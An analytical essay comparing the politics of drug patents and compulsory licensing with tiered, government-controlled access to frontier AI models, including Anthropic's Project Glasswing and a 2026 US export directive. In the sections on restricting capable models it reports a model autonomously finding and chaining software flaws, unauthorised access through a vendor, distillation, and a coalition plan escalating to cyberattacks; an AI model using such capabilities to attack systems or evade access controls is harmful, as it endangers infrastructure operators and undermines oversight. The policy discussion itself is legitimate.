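When Thailand's government overrode Abbott's patent in 2007, it rejected the price and claimed the right to decide for itself when patients' needs outweigh a patent. That is a claim about legitimacy, which can mean an institution's right to make rules or the belief of those it governs that it has that right. Governments seldom say whether they hold that belief, but they reveal it by whether they follow a rule without being threatened or try to evade or rewrite it. Thailand was testing a rule from a trade treaty.

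### What TRIPS required

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) took effect in January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established. It required every WTO member to offer 20-year patents on new products and processes in all fields, including medicine. The requirement to offer patents on products mattered most because India had granted patents only on ways of making a medicine, so an Indian company could legally sell the same molecule if it found another way to make it.

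According to Scherer and Watal (2001), in *Post-Trips Options for Access to Patented Medicines in Developing Countries*, developing countries that did not yet grant product patents on medicines had until January 2005 to do so, and the least developed had until January 2006. The delay was shorter than it looked, because they had to accept patent applications from 1995 onwards and give some applicants up to five years of exclusive sales while the applications were pending. Other WTO members could retaliate against the trade of a country that broke the rules and did not correct the breach.

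Fewer than 20 developing countries in the WTO refused product patents on medicines in 1995, but they included India, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt. Others, such as South Korea, Mexico and Thailand, had changed their laws shortly before, under pressure from the United States. Several rich countries had also been late to allow such patents. Germany excluded medicines from patents until 1968, Switzerland until 1977, Italy until 1978 and Spain until 1992. Poorer countries could fairly complain that they had to adopt a rule that these countries had put off until they were rich.

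It was uncertain how much the rule would raise prices. *Workshop on Differential Pricing and Financing of Essential Drugs*, Watal's background note for a meeting in April 2001, reviews three detailed simulations for India and Argentina. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the prices of newly patentable medicines rose by around 200% on average, but under others they rose by less than 30%. Watal also points out that fewer than 20 of the roughly 300 medicines on the World Health Organization's essential list were under patent anywhere. This offers limited reassurance, because affordability was one of the criteria for the list and the dispute was over new HIV medicines.

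India and Brazil had led the opposition to putting patents into a trade treaty at all. Developing countries got the delays, some loosely worded exceptions, and promises of better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods. Argentina, Brazil, Guatemala, Morocco and Turkey then introduced product patents years before the deadline. This does not necessarily mean they accepted the rule, since a government that fears trade sanctions may comply early with a rule it thinks unjust.

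### The suit against South Africa

South Africa already granted patents on medicines, so its dispute was about the exceptions to them. In 1997 its parliament passed a law allowing the health minister to authorise parallel imports of patented medicines from countries where they were sold for less. The law also required pharmacists to offer generics and created a committee on prices. In February 1998 the industry's South African association and about 40 companies sued, naming President Nelson Mandela as the first defendant. They argued that the law breached the constitution and TRIPS by letting the minister override patents almost at will. This argument had some force because the law was loosely drafted.

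The US government supported the companies at first and put South Africa on a trade watch list. It relented in 1999, after AIDS activists repeatedly disrupted Vice-President Al Gore's campaign events. When the hearing opened in Pretoria in March 2001, the judge let the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, join the case. The companies now faced sworn evidence about people dying without treatment, and would probably be asked to justify their prices. On 19 April they dropped the case and agreed to pay the government's legal costs. The government promised to respect TRIPS and to consult the industry on how it applied the law.

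The meeting Watal wrote for had ended eight days earlier. It was about how companies might adapt their prices to what poorer countries could pay. The case in Pretoria was about whether a government needed a company's permission to buy elsewhere, and that question would have remained open even if the company had set a price the country could pay.

South Africa kept its law but got no ruling on whether the law complied with TRIPS. Afterwards it stayed within the patent system and did not issue compulsory licences for HIV medicines. Cheaper generics came partly through competition law. In 2003 the Competition Commission found that GSK and Boehringer Ingelheim had abused their market power, and both companies settled by licensing generic manufacturers.

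### The Doha Declaration

African governments took the dispute to the WTO and secured a special session on medicines in June 2001. They and other developing countries wanted ministers to declare that nothing in TRIPS would prevent a member from protecting public health. The United States and Switzerland, which have large drug industries, preferred narrower wording about epidemics and emergencies. The American position became harder to defend that October. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro unless the company cut its price.

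Ministers reached a compromise in Doha on 14 November. They declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health, while reaffirming their commitment to the treaty. Each government could choose its grounds for a compulsory licence, decide what counted as a national emergency, and set its own rule on parallel imports. The least developed countries were exempt from patent rules on medicines until 2016, a deadline WTO members later extended to 2033.

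On a fair reading, the treaty already contained most of what the declaration said. Watal's note, written seven months before the declaration, lists compulsory licences and freedom over parallel imports among the treaty's flexibilities. The declaration mainly settled who could interpret those flexibilities, the issue South Africa had been fighting over.

TRIPS still allowed compulsory licences mainly for the home market, which was of little use to countries without drug factories. Scherer and Watal report that about a third of countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imported all their medicines in 1989. In 2003 WTO members agreed to let manufacturers export under such licences, but the process required a lot of paperwork. Over the next two decades, manufacturers completed only one order under the arrangement, a Canadian company's shipments of HIV medicine to Rwanda in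 2008 and 2009.

Developing countries accepted patents somewhat more readily after Doha. The declaration seems to have kept their governments working within the system without persuading them that it was fair. It probably made it easier for them to agree to the round of trade talks launched at the same conference, which many of them had resisted. India introduced product patents on schedule in 2005, though not for minor changes to known medicines. But in October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other protections on all COVID-19 products. After 20 months they got a much narrower decision that mostly eased vaccine exports, and the same grievance came up again in the negotiations for the Pandemic Agreement.

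### Compulsory and voluntary licences

A government that wants a compulsory licence must normally try to negotiate with the patent owner first, and must pay for using the patent. It may skip the negotiation in an emergency or when it is buying for public programmes. In 2007 Brazil issued a compulsory licence for the HIV medicine efavirenz. Merck was charging about $1.59 a pill and offered a 30% discount, but Indian manufacturers could supply a generic for about $0.45.

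Using this power carries risks that the treaty does not mention. After Thailand issued its licence, Abbott withdrew its applications to register new medicines there, and the United States moved the country to a more serious trade watch list. Brazil could risk a confrontation because it was a large market with its own drug industry, but the same right was much less useful to Honduras.

Under a voluntary licence, the patent owner allows chosen manufacturers to make a generic and sell it in countries that the owner lists. Patients can get a very low price without a legal fight, and the owner keeps its richer markets. But developing countries had asked at Doha for the power to decide, and under a voluntary licence the company still decides.

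### Lenacapavir

Gilead's lenacapavir, injected twice a year, prevented nearly all HIV infections in two large trials. The first trial enrolled women in South Africa and Uganda. The second enrolled men and transgender and non-binary people in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and the United States. In October 2024, before asking any regulator to approve the drug for prevention, Gilead (2024) licensed six manufacturers to sell generics in 120 countries without paying royalties. It also promised to supply those countries at no profit until the generics could meet demand.

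The generic price of $40 a year became public in 2025. Fierce Pharma's *Generics makers to sell Gilead's Yeztugo at $40 a year* describes the two deals behind it, one between Dr Reddy's and a group of health organisations including Unitaid and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other between Hetero and the Gates Foundation. Under the first deal, the starting course of tablets that patients also need costs no more than $17. ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026) notes that a year of daily preventive pills also costs $40.

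*FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reported on 2 November that the US regulator had cleared the Dr Reddy's version 16 months after Gilead's own. That was fast by the standards of earlier HIV medicines. The first supplies should arrive by the end of the year, probably in countries including Zambia. Gilead has so far been the only supplier, and demand has exceeded its deliveries. In April Gilead (2026) raised its commitment, backed by the US government and the Global Fund, to supplying up to 3 million people by 2028. In July a Gilead executive expected 600,000 users by the end of 2026. By early November just over 125,000 people in Africa had started taking the drug.

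The list of 120 countries leaves out most of Latin America. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) names 14 excluded countries there, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, which all hosted the second trial. The Access to Medicine Foundation also lists excluded countries outside the region, including Algeria, China, Iraq and Jordan. Make Medicines Affordable counts 26 excluded countries and territories, which together have more than a quarter of the world's new infections. With about 1.3 million new infections worldwide each year, that is at least 325,000 people a year.

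Gilead describes the covered countries as "high-incidence, resource-limited" and mostly low- and lower-middle-income. Income alone does not explain the list, which includes Thailand, South Africa and Botswana but not Guatemala, El Salvador or Jordan, where average incomes are lower than Thailand's. High rates of HIV in southern Africa explain some of the difference. But Gilead's announcement gives no threshold for income or incidence, so an excluded government cannot work out how close it came to qualifying.

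Brazil is the clearest example of exclusion in practice. Its health minister, Alexandre Padilha, told the international AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro in July 2026 that talks with Gilead over its twice-yearly HIV injection had stalled. Health Policy Watch's *New HIV Frontier* (2026) reported Padilha as saying that Gilead wanted ten times the price paid by Indonesia and Thailand. Bahia Notícias' *Farmacêutica recusa oferta do Brasil por injeção semestral contra HIV* instead applies that multiple to Brazil's offer. It reports that the ministry offered up to $400, as much as ten times what similar countries pay, at a meeting later that week, and that Gilead refused. The second account is more likely to be right, because it gives the amount and draws on the ministry's own statement. Gilead confirmed the meeting but would not discuss the offer.

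In October, Brazil's price regulator capped the price of a twice-yearly HIV drug at 20,900 reais per injection, according to Bahia Notícias' *Injeção semestral contra HIV terá preço máximo de R$ 20,9 mil*. The public health system would presumably negotiate a lower price, but the gap is enormous.

| Lenacapavir for prevention | Price per person per year |
|---|---|
| US list price | $28,218 |
| Maximum consumer price in Brazil, at the August exchange rate | about $8,200 |
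| Brazil's offer for its public programme, which Gilead refused | up to $400 |
| Generic in the 120 licensed countries | $40 |

Health organisations mostly welcomed the $40 price but condemned the list. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental body of developing countries, called the price good news for the 120 countries on it, but argued that the fall from $28,218 showed how excessive the original price was. That inference goes too far, because a generic price covers almost none of the cost of research. MSF (2026) demands the $40 price in every low- and middle-income country and wants governments to issue compulsory licences if Gilead refuses. Antonio Flores, an MSF adviser, objected to the company's authority over access: "Gilead alone should not decide who gets lenacapavir and who doesn't." In a statement that Public Citizen published, Latin American groups asked Gilead to explain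 its prices and withdraw patent applications they consider unjustified. Critics also object to clauses that they say forbid the licensed manufacturers to supply an excluded country even if it issues a compulsory licence. If so, the voluntary licence makes the right confirmed at Doha harder to use, because the manufacturers best able to supply these countries have agreed not to do so.

Gilead replies that its licences were the fastest way to achieve a lasting increase in access, and that everyone who took part in the trials can have lenacapavir until it reaches their country. In September it agreed with the Pan American Health Organization on a way to supply Latin America. Make Medicines Affordable points out that neither side has published a price, a quantity or a delivery date. Gilead has also signed a memorandum with Fiocruz, the Brazilian government's medical research institute, about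 possibly producing the drug in the region.

Brazil has so far neither overridden the patent nor accepted Gilead's terms. It turned to a competitor, ViiV, which offered what Padilha called "an acceptable price" for cabotegravir, a preventive injection given every two months. ViiV's own generic licence covers 90 countries and also omits most of Latin America. The episode shows how a buyer shut out of the best product can substitute a somewhat less convenient one from a company willing to deal.

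### The American complaint

Gilead is also involved in a dispute over high prices in the United States. Americans pay far more for patented medicines than people in other rich countries do, and on 12 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to seek "most favoured nation" prices, meaning prices as low as those comparable countries pay. The health department set the target as the lowest price in any OECD country whose GDP per person is at least 60% of the American level.

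In July Trump wrote to 17 companies, demanding such prices for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, and for all newly launched medicines. He also encouraged the companies to charge more abroad, provided the extra revenue went towards lowering American prices. By mid-January 2026, 16 of the 17, including Gilead, had signed agreements, generally in return for relief from threatened tariffs. Most of the terms are confidential, but the pricing rule for a voluntary Medicaid scheme is more explicit. It uses the second-lowest price, after discounts and an adjustment for national income, among Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland.

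This is external reference pricing by the world's largest drug market, and it gives companies a strong reason to raise prices in the reference countries or delay launches there. Some have acted on it. Eli Lilly raised the British list price of its obesity drug Mounjaro by up to 170% in September 2025, though not for the National Health Service. Bristol Myers Squibb said it would launch its schizophrenia drug Cobenfy in Britain at the American price. In December Britain agreed to pay about 25% more for new medicines, and the United States agreed to exempt British drug exports from tariffs. These are individual decisions made under several pressures at once. There is no known measurement of the policy's effect on average foreign prices or on the number of launches abroad.

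Both formulas exclude poor countries, so a $40 injection in Zambia does not lower what Gilead may charge in the United States. They also exclude Brazil, so they cannot explain why Gilead refused $400. The company may still worry that other Latin American governments would ask for the same price, or that American politicians would quote it.

Danzon and Towse deny that low prices in poor countries raise prices in rich ones. The order's complaint was that other rich countries were "freeloading" on research that Americans pay for. No treaty sets out how countries should divide that cost, so companies and national regulators divided it through hundreds of separate bargains, and the United States, the largest payer, eventually refused to accept the result. Unlike South Africa in 1998, it could use tariffs to press for new terms.

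### Discounts, rights and alliances

Gilead's licences have done more to provide medicine cheaply and quickly than the export mechanism that followed Doha. A discount can be worth more to patients than a right that few governments can use. But Brazil had no basis for claiming the discount, and the protests in Rio were as much about that as about money. The Doha rights delivered less medicine directly, but dissatisfied governments could invoke them and had a forum in which to ask for more, which may be why their complaints so often took the form of proposals to the WTO.

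A published rule is also easier for an excluded country to understand and challenge than a seller's discretion. The least developed countries know when their exemption from medicine patents ends, and they have twice asked for and won an extension. Guatemala does not know what would get it onto Gilead's list. The White House's framework for AI models creates a similar problem, because the criteria for its "trusted partners" are secret and nobody outside the process can contest them.

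South Africa is now excluded from US support for lenacapavir on political grounds. Gilead's licence covers the country, where about eight million people live with HIV, more than in any other country. But the US government, which helps pay for the drug elsewhere in Africa, has declined to support South Africa's programme. Trump had cut off aid in 2025 over the country's land law and its genocide case against Israel. The programme began with a target of 30,000 people, funded largely by the Global Fund. South Africa would have to change its policies to win US support, whereas Brazil may still be able to reach a deal with Gilead by offering more money.

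The American directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models was closer to South Africa's case than to Brazil's, because it excluded customers by nationality, regardless of what they were willing to pay. Their governments also could not solve the problem with a compulsory licence, as Thailand had. A government can authorise a local factory to copy a patented medicine because the patent publicly describes the invention. The weights of a closed model are secret and stored on servers abroad, where such a licence would not apply.

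## The case for restricting the most capable models

Defenders of restrictions on frontier models regard controlled access as a safety measure because they fear what some users, in every country, would do with the models. Gilead, by contrast, does not keep the drug lenacapavir out of Guatemala for fear of misuse. Anthropic and the US government disagreed over the June 2026 directive, but both accept versions of the safety argument. They think trusted users should get certain models first and the government should be able to stop a release.

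### The same skill attacks and defends

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it or exploit it, and until recently few people could do either. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 estimate that turning a flaw into working attack code took specialists about three weeks on average. Because specialists were scarce, attackers concentrated on better targets, which protected many badly defended organisations. A model that can do the specialists' work removes the shortage and, with it, this protection.

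According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws, nearly all of them without human direction. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Maintainers have fixed all of these flaws. Anthropic concluded that such a model could do great harm or help repair many flaws, depending on who had it first, and expected other developers to build similar models soon. For these reasons, it started Project Glasswing and postponed general release until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

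Keeping the group small also reduces the chance of a leak. Suppose each organisation with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting a criminal in, perhaps through a stolen password. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 5%. It is 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. The true rate is unknown, but Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reported within six weeks of Mythos's launch that at least one group had got into the model through one of Anthropic's vendors.

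The same reasoning applies to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Distillation requires many outputs, and a company with few customers can monitor each one more closely. But this protection cannot last if the programme succeeds, because Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools.

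### What a head start has to achieve

The clearest account of how delay works comes from a critic of permanent restriction, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It runs as follows:

1. A developer with a very large budget trains the first model that has some dangerous capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the reason to expect this: new capabilities tend to appear at the largest scale of computing, which few can afford.
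2. The developer gives the model to defenders, who repair what they can while attackers still work with weaker tools.
3. Chips and training methods improve, so the same capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. More developers build it, and some release it without safeguards.
4. Attackers get the capability, but find fewer weaknesses than they would have found at the start.

Toner calls the time between the first model's arrival and the spread of its equivalents an "adaptation buffer". Prices have fallen, as the theory predicts. Anthropic charged Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, and seven months later it charged about a third as much for the more advanced Mythos 5.2. However, one seller's prices are only a rough guide to what a rival would spend to catch up.

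The conditions for success follow from a simple inequality. Let L be the time between the first defenders' access and the attackers'. A software company joins the programme after time a, needs time r to find and repair a flaw, and its customers need time u to install the repair. The customers are safe from that flaw if

a + r + u < L

Suppose the head start, L, is nine months. If a company joins immediately and repairs the flaw in three months, a hospital that takes four more months to install the update has two months to spare. If the company joins two months late, as Glasswing's second group did, the hospital has no time to spare. If the hospital runs an old system that nobody maintains any more, the fix could take indefinitely long, so the head start doesn't protect it.

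In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which would mean Anthropic had almost no lead to begin with. That seems too strong, because Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently and, as Just Security reports, judged its cyber abilities a "step up" from other frontier models.

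Schneier's other complaint, that almost nobody had patched anything, has better support. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by 22 May, 45 days into the programme, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and only 97 were confirmed as fixed. At that pace the maintainers would need about two years to fix the rest, and would have to work two to four times faster to finish within Anthropic's 6 to 12 months. This projection is crude, because many of the reports were recent and the count leaves out the repairs that Glasswing members made to their own products. But Anthropic agrees that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

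Restricting a model therefore helps only to the extent that defenders use the time it gives them. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon, who had proposed a programme similar to Anthropic's a year before it launched, compare a wasted head start to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the policy ended. To avoid a similar failure, Ee and Kraprayoon want a government programme that identifies the most exposed operators, builds tools that suit them and sends engineers to install the tools. A hospital or water company cannot just install a frontier model and start using it, and may have nobody to supervise it.

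People without access to a restricted model can still be protected by it. As well as offering its own Mythos 5 code scans, Anthropic began working in August with security companies to build the model into products that return only a patch or an alert. It argued that most of the danger comes from direct access, so it could safely offer these results to many more people. It also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. This may be the best answer to the complaint that tiered access abandons those outside it, since a repair to Linux can protect a server in Lagos as well as one in London, provided someone installs it there.

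The theory suits cybersecurity better than biology. A model that finds a software flaw can usually help repair it, and the repair can spread in days. But when a model helps someone make a virus, it does not also protect people from infection. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines faster. Most of this is slow work for governments, and early access to the model matters less than it does in cybersecurity. Toner also doubts that a delay would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and does not offer delay as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

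### Why a government might choose the users

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June justified the directive by the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's account had not mentioned this reason. A developer can check a customer's passport and company registration, but it may not know whom the customer is acting for. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that developers design their programmes without a full view of the threats, whereas the government has classified intelligence.

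The fear of diversion also explains why officials refused exceptions for allies. If a model might leak once foreigners have it, each exemption adds another way for it to leak. When Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption at the G7 summit, an administration official called the idea "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. Two weeks later Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

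Governments are also accountable to voters and courts in a way that companies are not, which matters because a decision about who may use a model to defend a power grid affects millions of people. In the spring, European officials were asking why a private American company was making choices that affected their national security. Moving the decision to Washington only partly addresses their concern, because Europeans do not vote in American elections.

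### Enforcing limits without every country

Delay assumes that other developers will catch up. Some people want to prevent that altogether for the most dangerous systems, which requires a way to deal with countries that refuse to cooperate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The limit is a hundred times lower than the threshold in the American diffusion rule of 2025, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>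 operations, would have exceeded it. Unlike tiered access, the ban would also bind American companies, and everyone could keep using existing models.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's enforcement plan relies on the small number of companies that make AI chips. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three Korean and American firms dominate the market for the memory the chips need. A coalition that included these countries could refuse to sell chips and equipment to outsiders. It could also inspect its own data centres to stop outsiders from secretly renting computing power, and forbid its citizens to work on banned projects anywhere. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out.

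Countries that joined the coalition could use its computers for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Holdouts would face trade restrictions. If one of them came close to building superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

On this argument, the support of most developing countries would make enforcement easier, but the coalition could start without it. Scher and colleagues insist, however, that the halt itself must cover every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. They claim that the two powers could persuade nearly every other country to join and could suppress any development in the rest.

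MIRI's team concedes that watching outsiders would be expensive, that researchers might move abroad, and that better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. The coalition could respond to better algorithms by lowering its thresholds, but each reduction would bring more computers under inspection. Toner's distinction is that chip controls are realistic against a project that needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but useless against someone with eight in a basement. A coalition might therefore hold back superintelligence for years and still fail to keep today's AI hacking abilities from criminals.

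The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than MIRI's team suggests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. North Korea built them despite heavy sanctions. MIRI thinks a single unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone, so by its own reasoning AI restrictions would have to prevent even one such violation.

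The plan also needs the cooperation of China, the main target of American chip controls. Exclusion could make Beijing less willing to help police other countries. But Just Security argues that China has more reason to negotiate over AI security if it cannot use Mythos to defend itself.

### Secret criteria, alliances and revocable access

Six days after the June directive, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick what standards and evidence the department had used, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. The government replied mostly at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency BIS, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that such a letter needed no review by other departments. He cited the June executive order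 as the current framework and did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of what alarmed the testers could help people repeat it. But that does not justify hiding the procedure, the decision-maker or the grounds for appeal. The members of Congress offered to hear sensitive answers in a classified session, but a foreign government whose banks have lost access does not have that option.

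Anthropic has gone further towards publishing its rules. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has set out three levels of access, and the requirements it lists concern identity, security and the applicant's work:

| Level | Main use | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
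| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None; reviewed with the US government |

Applicants can now see what the company requires, and those it rejects can try again after seven days. The Red Team level may still favour richer organisations, because an in-house team has to show evidence such as a recognised security certificate or a bug-bounty programme that has paid outsiders for at least a year. The US government's role in decisions at the top level remains opaque.

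Critics also say that tiers follow alliances more than risk. The reported list of Glasswing countries fits this, and Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Kenya is not on the list, though a payments company in Nairobi might serve tens of millions of people and guard its passwords well. Defenders can reply that alliance is a rough guide to risk, because an allied government is more likely to prosecute theft and less likely to commit it. They can also point to Anthropic's stated test, which is how many people an attack would harm.

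The June directive does not fit the criticism, because it shut out Britain along with China. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, warning that the order could help America's adversaries more, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

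Most supporters of restriction accept that providers must be able to revoke access. If a criminal steals a defender's password, the provider has to cut off the account at once, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" when it sees a breach of its policies. The directive, by contrast, removed users who had broken no rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Kessler preferred to keep the existing powers in reserve, and told the hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

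Those tools may be legally weaker than they look. Mayer Brown notes that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and that Congress has been considering a bill to cover it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. A statute could settle the question and give American companies a way to appeal, but a bank in São Paulo would benefit only if Congress extended that right to foreign customers.

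## The case for wide availability and open-weight models

Several groups want the best models sold more widely or released with open weights, for different reasons. American advocates of AI exports want to stop foreign customers from turning to China. Safety researchers in poorer countries want models that they can examine and repair. Some governments and local developers want public services that no foreign official can switch off. A cheap subscription to a closed American model would satisfy the export advocates but not a government that fears being cut off. A bank in São Paulo that loses access to an American model has nobody to appeal to, but it can download an open-weight model instead.

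### Losing customers to a rival

The commercial and strategic argument assumes that most buyers don't need the best model. If an American company refuses to sell to them or charges too much, a competitor will offer one that is good enough. The buyers then train staff, write software and perhaps build data centres around it, which makes switching to another model expensive. The competitor earns money for its next model and gets a say in how the country regulates data security and model safety. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) makes this case to Washington, adding that widely used models also influence how people see the world.

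Price is the main reason to expect buyers to leave American providers. Carnegie reports that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20% to 40% less than American ones. The price gap between models can be much wider. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable is more capable, but a clinic may not need the extra capability to translate its appointment letters.

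The US government had accepted much of this argument before it restricted any model. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* explains that Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025, set up a programme to make the United States the world's supplier of AI. Less than a year later, his administration ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreigner. Its chip rule of November 2026 also partly conflicts with the case for exports. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to two of the five markets Carnegie had recommended concentrating on, which were Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The rule exempts American companies, which reduces the conflict because Carnegie mainly wanted to promote American cloud services and models.

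Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that Washington is focusing on the race to build the best model and neglecting a "diffusion" race over whose models the world uses. Many African developers have moved to Chinese open-weight models. Munga thinks they are "choosing what China offers" rather than acting out of loyalty to China, and might choose differently if American companies offered something competitive.

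Munga's best example is Sunflower, a Ugandan model for several languages. Its developer built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but has used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read well. An American company won this developer back by publishing a suitable model. But the developer switched easily, which also weakens the claim that the first company to win a customer will keep them.

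Losing a customer matters more when switching suppliers is expensive. Suppose an American model would save a hospital $10,000 a year. If switching to it only requires adjusting and retesting one program, for $5,000, the hospital recovers the cost in six months. If the hospital also has to replace servers and retrain staff, for $100,000, recovering the cost takes ten years, and it will probably keep its current system. Sunflower looks like a case where switching is cheap, while Carnegie's argument about lasting influence mostly concerns cases where switching is expensive because the supplier also provides the cloud and the data centre. A few weeks without Fable 5 may therefore have cost American companies less than a refusal to build data centres would.

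The argument would fail if customers came back as soon as a restriction ended, or if supplying a country's AI gave no influence over its rules. The second possibility is hard to test because a government may buy from a country whose rules it already likes. Chinese models do not yet dominate government-backed AI projects. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks these projects worldwide. Its paper *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds Meta's Llama in 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose what they built on. But Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries.

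### Testing and repairing models locally

Anthropic hopes to protect outsiders by sending them fixes, but advocates of openness think countries should also be able to find and fix problems themselves. An early 2025 Brookings essay on African AI safety gives the reasons. Developers test their models mostly in English, so they can miss failures that appear only in other languages. A model that refuses to write disinformation in English might write it in Hausa, and a Nigerian tester is more likely to notice. A tester who has the weights can also retrain the model to correct the failure without waiting for a company abroad.

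Researchers who want to test a closed model have to ask for access. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher interviewed for the Brookings essay, described meeting scepticism when asking. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* argues more broadly that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous". It concedes that criminals can abuse open models but adds that they can abuse proprietary technology too.

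The most useful example is Kimi K2.7's success when Anthropic tested it, after the June directive, on the flaws in Amazon's report. A bank that had lost access to Fable 5 could have looked for those flaws with Kimi K2.7, which needed no American permission. The example is limited evidence, however, because the comparison covered no other flaws.

Much of this testing doesn't require open weights. An ordinary account is enough to try prompts in Hausa, and the Brookings essay uses "open-access AI" for any form of model-sharing, including paid access through a provider's servers. The weights matter for repairing a model or inspecting it more closely, but even with them, testers usually cannot see the training data. Developers generally publish that data only with fully open-source models, so Munga is mistaken in writing that open-weight models come with all of it.

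The essay gives openness only qualified support. Most of it explains why African researchers struggle to use the models they can already get, and it concludes that open access cannot by itself give their countries a meaningful part in AI safety. The case for self-protection would fail if local testers rarely found anything that developers had missed, or if attackers gained more than defenders from being able to alter a model. The second is a serious possibility because the safeguards in open models are so weak.

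### Control over public services

The autonomy argument is that a country should own or control the AI its public services need, because a provider or its government may withdraw a closed model for reasons unrelated to the customer. A tax office or hospital that depends on the model may then need months to replace it.

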